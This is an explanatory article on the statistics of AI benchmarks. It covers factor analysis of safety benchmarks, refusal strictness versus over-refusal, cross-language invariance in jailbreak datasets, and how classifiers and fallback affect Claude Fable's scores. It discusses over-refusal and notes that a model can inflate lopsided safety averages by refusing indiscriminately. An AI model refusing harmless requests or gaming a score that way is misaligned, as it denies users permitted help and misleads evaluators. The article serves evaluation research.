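Most of the methods start from correlations. If AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, the two benchmarks may measure the same latent trait. Statisticians call a trait estimated from correlations a *factor*.

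One method for counting dimensions, used in the HarmBench audit, is to examine the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For twelve benchmarks, the matrix has twelve eigenvalues, which add up to 12. In these invented examples, the benchmarks form two groups of six, and any two benchmarks in the same group correlate at 0.85.

| Correlation between the groups | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above 1 |
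|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 9.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −0.85 | 10.35 | 0.15 | 1 |

Two large eigenvalues indicate two traits when the groups are uncorrelated, but groups that are perfectly negatively correlated measure a single trait in opposite directions.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that this regularly keeps too many factors, because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. *Parallel analysis* is stricter. The analyst simulates many random datasets with as many rows and columns as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in, typically, 95% of the random datasets.

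Both rules can miss a second trait that correlates strongly with the first, as in the middle row of the table. Something similar probably happened in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which studied twelve capability benchmarks and 96 model configurations. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, below the random cutoff of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. But when Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work and predicted it from the other eleven, a three-factor summary did better than a plain average, with a typical error of 0.433 standard deviations instead of 0.474. The three-factor summary was better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and worse with methods based on decision trees.

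Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the small sample. But with unlimited data every random eigenvalue would be 1, and the observed eigenvalue of 0.91 would still fall below that. The strong correlation between the factors seems a better explanation.

Parallel analysis can also keep far too many dimensions when run on individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got an upper bound of 22 dimensions from 5,055 safety items and 134 models, and they warn that the method over-counts when there are many more items than models. Stewart and colleagues used their eigenvalue check only as a screen.

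*Fit indices* measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. Two common ones are RMSEA, where values below 0.06 conventionally mean a close fit, and CFI, where values above 0.95 are acceptable. These indices are less reliable with few benchmarks, because a model can then have nearly as many adjustable numbers as there are correlations to match. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations between them, while a three-factor model has 21 adjustable numbers and a four-factor model has 26.

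Held-out prediction, the main method in the HarmBench audit, guards against choosing a needlessly complex statistical model. But a more complex model can predict consistently better by too small a margin to matter, or predict better only because the pool contains near-copies.

The BIC, another common criterion, adds a penalty for each extra parameter and can select too few factors in small samples. In simulations from *Exploratory graph analysis*, it undercounted the factors by 0.31 on average with 100 test-takers, while the average error of parallel analysis was close to zero. With 500 or more test-takers, neither method was off on average.

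Published estimates of the number of factors in capability benchmarks vary widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, across ten benchmarks and 156 models. This agrees with Zhu's result, but the two findings are not independent because both used scores from Artificial Analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors after a parallel analysis of a different leaderboard, and Zhu cites other studies that found three and eight. Most of these results are compatible with one strong general factor and some weaker ones, whose number depends on the method.

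### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released the largest study of this kind on safety. The team, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For the factor analysis, they used the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight values of θ, and looked for factors in the correlations between those values.

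One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. RMSEA was a poor 0.32 with one factor and fell with each added factor, but stayed above 0.06. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and the researchers chose three.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
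| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | Text-similarity model |
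| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching of set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health questions | Matching of set phrases |

*Refusal strictness* is the best-supported dimension. θ on HarmBench and θ on SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This is the opposed case from the eigenvalue table, where the benchmarks measure opposite ends of one dimension. Refusal strictness is close to willingness with the sign reversed.

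The other two factors are harder to interpret because each is based on only two benchmarks. Such a factor accounts for little except the correlation between its two benchmarks, which is 0.58 for AdvBench and Health-ORSC. If that factor affects no other benchmark, its correlations with these two only have to multiply to 0.58, so they could be 0.76 and 0.76, or 0.60 and 0.97. Correlations with the other six benchmarks narrow the possibilities somewhat, but the researchers probably wouldn't have found the factor if they had left out either benchmark.

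The factor names also fit loosely. Do-Not-Answer belongs to the truthfulness factor, although it tests whether models decline risky questions. AdvBench is a list of plain harmful requests, with nothing contextual about them. The benchmarks don't divide cleanly between the factors either. Truthfulness and refusal strictness have a correlation of only 0.01, so two benchmarks that each depended on a different one of these factors alone should be nearly uncorrelated. But AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, so at least one of them must depend on something more.

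The factors may also partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored, which is shown in the last column of the table. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as judge, both in the contextual harm factor use phrase matching, and both in the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models.

There is separate evidence that scoring has effects of this size. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to study why some benchmarks rank models similarly. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks judged by a language model. Scoring all eight safety benchmarks with one judge,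 where their formats allow it, would show whether the two smaller factors still appear.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT models to individual items, holding out entire AI models rather than scattered responses. Dividing their results by the number of responses gives the typical probability that each IRT model assigned to a held-out AI model's actual responses.

| Dimensions | Log-loss per response | Typical probability | BIC |
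|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

Each added dimension helps less than the one before, and BIC is lowest at two dimensions. Going from one dimension to four raises the typical probability by less than three percentage points. Some of that gain may come from similarities between related models, since 36 of the 192 models are versions of Qwen.

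The researchers consider it a robust conclusion that there are at least two dimensions, but say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. That seems right. One dimension is too few for this set of benchmarks, mainly because truthfulness has little to do with refusal, and the case for a third is weak.

### BenchMIRT

All eight of those benchmarks concern safety, so the analysis could not find a separate dimension for capability. *BenchMIRT*, which Ai2 published in September 2026, includes both kinds of benchmark. It is a multidimensional IRT model fitted to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. Without using these labels, the analysis recovered two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave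 the same two.

The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, and safer models happen to have lower values on the safety dimension. HarmBench's −0.90 in the safety column therefore means that safer models score much higher on that benchmark.

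WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, is the clearest case of a safety benchmark that measures something other than safety. Its score here is one minus accuracy, so better reasoning lowers it. Its correlation with safety is 0.21, which is not statistically significant and, if anything, runs in the opposite direction to HarmBench's. Among these models, a good WMDP score is mostly a sign of weak capability. However, all 100 models are open-weight, and the result would not carry over to a service whose classifier blocks biology questions, because refusals earn the same credit as ignorance.

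XSTest scores are related to both the reasoning and safety dimensions, but each dimension accounts for less than 30% of their variation. This may be because about half of XSTest's prompts are harmful and the rest are harmless but sound harmful. In WildJailbreak, scores on the 2,000 harmful prompts are more closely related to safety, while scores on the 250 harmless ones are more closely related to reasoning, possibly because a model has to understand a prompt to see that it is harmless.

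BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores almost entirely track reasoning ability. Many of its questions describe an ambiguous situation where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get these wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the question. Desai and colleagues also found, with different data, that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench's copyright items, which were also outliers in the audit, tend to track reasoning ability too.

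BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. The average score was slightly better at ranking models on new items. Ai2 notes that every model in the study dates from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The models therefore predate the classifiers that caused most of the refusals in Claude Fable 5's results.

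### Why studies disagree about refusal

Zhang and colleagues found a single dominant dimension in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, while Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench needed more than one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on a single dimension, but Desai and colleagues concluded that the two need separate traits, more so than any other pair of concepts they compared.

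The last disagreement may be mostly about scoring direction. Desai and colleagues compared a 1PL with one shared trait against separate 1PLs for each benchmark. In a 1PL, a higher θ always raises the chance of a pass, so a shared trait cannot represent two benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour. They reversed the scores of two other kinds of benchmark for this reason, but they don't mention reversing over-refusal. If they didn't, the separate 1PLs would fit better even if both benchmarks measured one tendency perfectly. Factor analysis avoids the problem because it allows negative relationships. The same data showed a strong inverse correlation between the two concepts, which fits a single dimension with two ends.

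The dimensions an analysis can find depend on which benchmarks it includes. BenchMIRT included six reasoning benchmarks, and harmless prompts leaned toward reasoning there. In the eight safety benchmarks, harmless prompts could only resemble or oppose refusal. The harmless prompts also differ between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench was much closer to other over-refusal tests than to any of the reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks they compared it with. Harmless prompts written to provoke refusals may measure willingness to answer, while those in WildJailbreak may also test whether a model can understand a convoluted request.

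The number of dimensions that appear depends on the set of models, because correlations depend on how much the models vary. Suppose two kinds of refusal each depend on a model's overall amount of safety training and on something specific to that kind. If the shared part has a variance of 4 and each specific part has a variance of 1, the two kinds correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. In a pool of similarly trained models, the shared part might have a variance of only 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Refusal would appear to have one dimension in the first pool and two in the second, although it works the same way in both.

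The number of dimensions found also depends on the number of models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 19 behavioural traits in altered versions of three base models. The analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions of each base model, but only one or two with 14 to 18. The smaller sets were also less varied, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

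Finally, the studies work at different levels. A factor analysis of benchmark scores cannot detect several traits inside one benchmark, because it starts with a single θ for each benchmark. The eight-benchmark study also used 296 HarmBench items, which suggests that it left out the 100 copyright items. Those items caused much of the separation in the HarmBench audit, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they look.

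### Evidence from inside the models

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, and a *direction* is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding in support of their one-dimensional result.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of refusal in three fairly small models, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete requests and of tasks the model cannot do. The kinds had distinct directions but shared a common core. Strengthening any of the directions made a model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the effects differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusals. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect,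 because in the main results most models with a strengthened direction refused nearly everything.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found different directions for the two in a multilingual model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation, and what the refusal decision responded to varied across the four models it studied.

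This evidence cannot settle how many dimensions a benchmark has, because a factor describes differences between models, while a direction describes a process within one model. If two models each had a single refusal mechanism but different subjects triggered it, a benchmark would show several dimensions. It would show only one if models had many separate refusal mechanisms that developers always trained together. A large first eigenvalue is therefore not enough to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. Activations also provide no information about a separate classifier that blocks a request before the model receives it.

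### Averaging harmful and harmless prompts

Many safety scores combine credit for refusing harmful prompts with credit for answering harmless ones. If models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, the effect of averaging the two depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. The table compares hypothetical models on an even mix and on a mix with eight harmful prompts for each harmless one, as in WildJailbreak.

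| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Score, even mix | Score, eight to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| Cautious | 95% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Permissive | 65% | 95% | 80% | 68% |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% | 11% |

With the lopsided mix, a model that refuses everything comes close to the top. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise an average safety score by refusing indiscriminately. This works whenever harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones, but not when the mix is even. With an even mix, the score equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, the measure RefusalBench used, so it reflects how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

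An even average is therefore meaningful, but it doesn't show how strict a model is. The cautious and permissive models in the table both score 80%, but a children's education service and a toxicology laboratory would probably choose different ones.

The equally weighted average of the two halves is also hard to measure precisely, because most of the differences between models cancel out. If the halves have equal spreads and correlate at −0.72, about the middle of the range for OR-Bench-Hard, their average retains 14% of the variation. The other 86% is variation in strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a related effect when they tried to reproduce a combined ranking on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79 for the plain average and 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. Reversing them makes the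 combined score more consistent but changes its meaning, because a model then gains points for refusing harmless requests.

Fitting a single-trait IRT model to the mixed items does not avoid the choice. If θ comes to represent strictness, the pass rate on harmless items falls as θ rises. A 2PL that allows only positive discriminations, like the one Spagliardi and colleagues use, would have to give those items nearly flat curves, so an adaptive test would rarely select them. An audit for wrong answer keys could also flag the harmless items because their pass rates fall, even though they are the only items that can reveal a model that refuses too much.

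## Testing whether scores compare across languages, developers and safeguards

A set of benchmarks has measurement invariance if it measures the same traits in the same way in each group being compared, for example in Swahili and in English, or with and without a safety classifier. A factor analysis of a mixed pool of models does not test this, because it shows only how many traits the benchmarks measure in the pool as a whole. Psychometricians usually test measurement invariance in steps, each stricter than the last.

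Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it with a linear model, in which the score on item *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>,

where ξ (xi) is the trait, α the intercept, λ the loading and ε noise. The loading corresponds to discrimination in an IRT model. The intercept corresponds to difficulty with the sign reversed, since an easier item has a higher intercept.

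### The three steps

| Step | What must be the same in every group | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | Only the structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings, or discriminations *a* | Spreads, and correlations between the trait and other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, or difficulties *b* | Average levels of the trait, and individual models from different groups |

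Factor analysts sometimes add a fourth step for equal noise. The 2PL has no separate noise term, so it does not need this step.

A test can fail the first step even when average scores look alike. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires in which agreeing with some items, called reversed items, lowers the score. A language model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average looks like an ordinary person's, although its answers do not depend on the content of the items.

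The analyst tests the steps by fitting a model for each one. The models are *nested*, meaning that each later model is the one before it with more parameters held equal across groups. With 100 items and two groups, a 2PL with separate parameters for each group has 400 parameters. Holding the discriminations equal removes 100 parameters and adds one, the second group's spread, which leaves 301. Holding the difficulties equal too removes another 100 and adds the second group's average, which leaves 202. If the parameters are equal, twice the drop in log-likelihood at each step follows a chi-square distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, so a value above about 123 is significant at the 5% level.

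In very large samples this test rejects invariance over trivial differences, so analysts often check a fit index as well. By one rule of thumb, they accept invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. But a fit index summarises the whole test, so it may barely change if a classifier blocks three items out of 100.

When a step fails, the analyst can let the offending items' parameters differ between the groups and keep the rest equal. This is called *partial invariance*, and the items kept equal are the anchors. Suppose every item has a = 1 and b = 0, and models in group B refuse 20 of the 100 items 40% of the time. A group B model with θ = 2 passes 81 items on average, while an equally capable group A model passes 88. If the analyst holds all the parameters equal, the group B model's estimated θ is 1.45. Letting the 20 items' parameters differ brings the estimate back to about 2. The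 raw totals still differ by seven, so under partial invariance the analyst can compare θ but not raw scores. Psychometricians disagree about how many items can differ before the comparison becomes unreliable.

### How refusals affect each step

Which step fails depends on how a safeguard changes the item. In an invented example, an item has an intercept of 0.50 and a loading of 0.20 for models without safeguards, so a model of average ability passes 50% of the time and a model one unit above average passes 70%.

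| Effect in the group with safeguards | Intercept | Loading | First step to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the pass rate by 15 points at every ability | 0.35 | 0.20 | Scalar |
| Blocks 40% of attempts | 0.30 | 0.12 | Metric |
| Blocks every attempt | 0 | 0 | Configural |

The middle row shows the gate model in linear form. Blocking 40% of attempts multiplies the whole line by 0.6, which flattens the slope as well as lowering the pass rate. An analyst who finds unequal loadings might conclude that the item measures something different in the two groups, when the difference comes from blocked attempts.

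The table assumes that other items are unaffected. If a classifier blocked 40% of attempts on every item, all the loadings would shrink by the same proportion. The analyst could mistake this change for a smaller spread of ability, and the metric step would pass.

A partial block also lowers the item's ceiling, which the 2PL cannot represent. An analyst with enough models to fit the 4PL can also test whether the ceiling, *d*, is equal in every group.

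### Separating models, languages and prompts in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues built departures from invariance into their IRT model. They used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each of 61 model configurations ten times on all 3,150 versions, which gave 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 rated each response, and a response passed if it refused or gave only general information that nobody could act on. As on HarmBench, θ therefore measures safety rather than capability.

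The chance that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub>[(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)]).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α<sub>i</sub> | Discrimination of the prompt |
| θ<sub>j</sub> | Safety of the model in English |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | Change in this model's safety in language *L* |
| β<sub>i</sub> | Hardness of the prompt in English |
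| γ<sub>L</sub> | Hardness that language *L* adds to every prompt |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | Hardness that language *L* adds to this prompt in particular |

The terms δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. A model with θ = 1.5 therefore has a σ(2.5), or 92%, chance of responding safely in English to a prompt with α = 1 and β = −1. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(1.0), or 73%. The log-odds fall by 1.5, of which 0.3 comes from the model, 0.2 from the language and 1 from this prompt's Swahili version.

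τ is DIF between languages, so a nonzero τ is a failure of the scalar step. The equation takes the metric step for granted, because α has no language subscript. That assumption is doubtful. A separate logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages for ordinary prompts, and in 3.0 for the prompts that the researchers chose as anchors. Correlated runs may have inflated both counts.

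The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues deal with this in two ways. First, they chose anchor prompts. They dropped prompts that nearly all or almost no models handled safely, computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language for the rest, and kept the 40 with the lowest averages. They gave the anchors' τ values a tight prior around zero, which still lets them move slightly away from it. Second, they gave the other τ values a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls most of them close to zero but leaves a few large ones almost untouched.

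Ordinary purification had failed here because no prompt was free of DIF in all ten languages. The sparse prior is a reasonable substitute if most prompts work alike across languages. If many do not, it will push real differences into γ or spread them among the other terms. The researchers simulated data with their estimated mix of positive and negative τ values. When half the prompts had DIF, 27% of the chosen anchors did too.

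Before fitting the equation, the researchers checked that one trait was enough. In the pooled MultiJail data, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above their threshold of 3, which supports using a single θ. On XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. To test the configural step, they would also have to repeat the analysis in each language and see whether the structure stays the same.

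### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English, whereas earlier studies had found that safety training works worst in languages with little training data.

| Developer | Configurations | Least safe in English | Underlying models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok) | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 1 |
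| Anthropic | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | 24 | 0 | 6 |

Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the equation, δ accounts for such differences, so they are impact rather than DIF, which means that these models actually refuse less in English.

The count of 22 overstates the evidence, because the 61 configurations are only 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings. Differences between models account for 99.7% of the variation in θ, so the configurations carry about as much information on θ as 16 independent models would. When the researchers refitted the equation with one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English, and four of those six are versions of Grok.

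A repeat of the study on XSafety, with 53 configurations, again found 22 that showed the reversal. This time eight fewer Grok configurations showed it, and eight from OpenAI now did. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one benchmark, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

A safe response in Javanese could also mean that the model did not understand the question. Capability is again a nuisance trait here, because a confused model gets the same score as a cautious one. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension and removed the responses that showed them, along with requests that the API had blocked.

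| Language | Unsafe, all responses | Unsafe, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes the gap. However, the judge had instructions to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so if a model half understands a Javanese prompt and refuses because one word looks alarming, that refusal still counts as genuine. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the other language, which could reflect either real caution or this kind of partial understanding.

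### The role of translation

If bad translations caused the DIF, τ should be higher where the translation is worse. But τ correlated at only about −0.10 with automatic measures of translation quality, which account for about 1% of its variation. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings correlated with τ at −0.01.

These figures probably understate the effect. The automatic measures correlated weakly with the native speakers' ratings, with averages from 0.09 in Chinese to 0.29 in Bengali, and a noisy measure weakens any correlation. The native speakers' ratings also varied little, since 89% of the translations were rated good or excellent.

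Translation clearly affects some extreme cases. The largest τ values belong to a question about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali version translated as warming up a car. Of the 50 most extreme prompts that native speakers rated, six were serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. These prompts are broken items, much like questions with a wrong answer key, and deleting or retranslating them is better than interpreting their results as a safety failure.

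Some well-translated prompts also had extreme τ values. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number.

Evaluators should be careful about using τ to pick out individual prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other languages as the reference, any two lists of the 100 highest τ values had about 55 in common on average. The finding about English was more stable and held for 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference they used.

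The researchers also tested the fitted model on hidden data, measuring how often it ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one. With scattered responses hidden, it did so 0.94 of the time with τ and 0.89 without it, so τ captures something real about the prompts. With a whole language hidden, the figure was 0.88, and τ made no difference because the model had no data on that language's prompts. With all of one developer's models hidden, it was 0.83, slightly worse than the 0.86 from looking up how often other developers' models had handled that prompt safely in that language.

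### Whether item parameters carry over between languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* examines the same question for capability tests. It fits separate IRT models for each language, using results from 102 language models on MGSM (250 mathematics problems in 11 languages) and 103 on Global MMLU (400 questions in seven languages). The table shows the average rank correlation of each item parameter between pairs of languages.

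| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Items that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, but an item that separates strong and weak models well in English may not do so in Thai. Item difficulty correlates more strongly between related languages, at 0.72 for German and Russian compared with 0.19 for French and Telugu.

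A low correlation is not a formal test of the metric step, because it could occur even under perfect invariance. If all the items had nearly the same discrimination, their order in each language would be mostly noise. To check for this, the paper splits the language models into halves, refits, and reports strong agreement within each language. The discriminations therefore seem to differ between languages. This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' assumption of one α per prompt, although their prompts test refusal and these items test knowledge and arithmetic.

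Item difficulty is also only partly invariant across languages. Nearly half of the MGSM items showed DIF. On Global MMLU, 31.8% of items differed in difficulty from their English versions after correction for each language's overall difficulty, and the share was 69% in Swahili. On both benchmarks, the shift in flagged items changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points.

These results affect shortened benchmarks. The paper used item parameters from one language to choose half the items, then ranked models in another language on those items. On Global MMLU, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when the items were chosen with a 1PL, 0.78 with a 2PL and 0.73 with a 3PL. On MGSM, it was 0.95 or 0.96 with all three. Choosing items by their average accuracy worked as well as using the 1PL, so IRT did not improve the selection here.

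English item parameters are a poor basis for detecting refusals in another language with a person-fit test. If translation makes several items harder that are easy in English, a model could fail them, and l<sub>z</sub> would flag the model as though it had refused them.

### Models from different developers

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance between language models either. Developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data, and the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning has blurred. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If fine-tuning raises a model's law score by ten percentage points, the model gains about 176 correct answers, and its chemistry score would have to fall by 58 points to cancel them. The model's total score rises, but they say it would be absurd to claim that legal training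 had raised its "general intelligence".

The example mainly shows that a total score depends on the mix of subjects. If an analyst treats the total as a measure of a single trait, the example also shows a failure of invariance. Among models with the same total, those with extra legal training would do better on the law questions and worse on the chemistry questions, which is DIF. Safety training can also cause DIF if it makes models do worse on pathogen biology questions, and better on the rest, than other models with the same total.

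One reply is that analysts can test for invariance, as Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend. The comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench was such a test. Sühr and colleagues also accept leaderboards for ranking models and encouraging competition, and object only to reading the scores as measurements of a trait.

Testing whether scores compare is difficult because the analyst needs a sample from a defined population. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few pretrained ones, and that researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample would be. But language models have an advantage over human test-takers, because a researcher can change one thing about a model and test it again.

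### The same weights with and without safeguards

Comparing Claude Fable with Claude Mythos comes close to that experiment, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 confirms that they have identical weights. Their θ is therefore the same, and an evaluator can compare them without anchors or a matching score. If both are given the same items with the same prompt, harness and effort setting, any difference beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

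Anthropic has published scores for both versions on only a few benchmarks. SWE-bench tests software repair, OSWorld tests the use of a computer's graphical interface, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

| Benchmark | Version | Mythos | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% |
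| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| ProgramBench | 5 | 84% to 93% | not reported |

The first three rows are consistent with the claim in Anthropic's launch announcement that Fable 5 performs like Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback. The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for version 5.1 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

Fable's version 5 scores include answers from its backup, Opus 4.8, which hides much of the safeguards' effect. According to Anthropic's system card for version 5, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials, and Opus 4.8 completed them. Fable therefore passed between 63.4% and 79.1% of all trials unaided. The lower figure assumes that Opus 4.8 passed every interrupted trial, and the higher figure assumes that Fable passed every trial it finished alone. If refusals counted as failures,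 Fable would trail Mythos by between 9 and 25 points, instead of 3.7.

ProgramBench is the extreme case. In each task, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how long it could work. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this type of task, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows in a chart that Fable 5's fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%. Fable 5's score would measure Opus 4.8 if fallback answers counted and would be near zero if they didn't, even though the underlying model can do these tasks.

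GPQA Diamond also allows a rough comparison. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests, while Fable 5 scored 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The two organisations ran the test separately, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain much of the gap of almost 39 points.

For version 5.1, Anthropic put most results for Fable and Mythos in a shared column, so readers can't see where the safeguards affected the scores. In June, the blogger thezvi had asked in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for separate scores on every benchmark and the percentage of tasks that triggered a safeguard. The version 5 card gives both for only one benchmark in the table, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

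### Limits of the comparison

Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so they share the refusals learned in training. Comparing them isolates only the part of willingness that the separate safeguards control. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, but their weights differ, and their capability may too.

The design also assumes that safeguards either block an answer or leave its quality unchanged. The first version of Fable 5's safeguards against work on developing language models violated this assumption by modifying the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic soon replaced that version with fallback to a weaker model. A safeguard that degrades answers would leave wrong answers in the log instead of refusals, so none of the methods for coding refusals would detect it.

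An evaluator also has to check which safeguards a copy of Mythos has. The version 5.1 card describes the Mythos used in Anthropic's tests as having no safeguards, whereas approved customers get a version with some safeguards relaxed. At the launch of version 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its first Mythos customers and planned a version for biologists that would lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards. Running all these versions on the same items would show how much each classifier affects scores.

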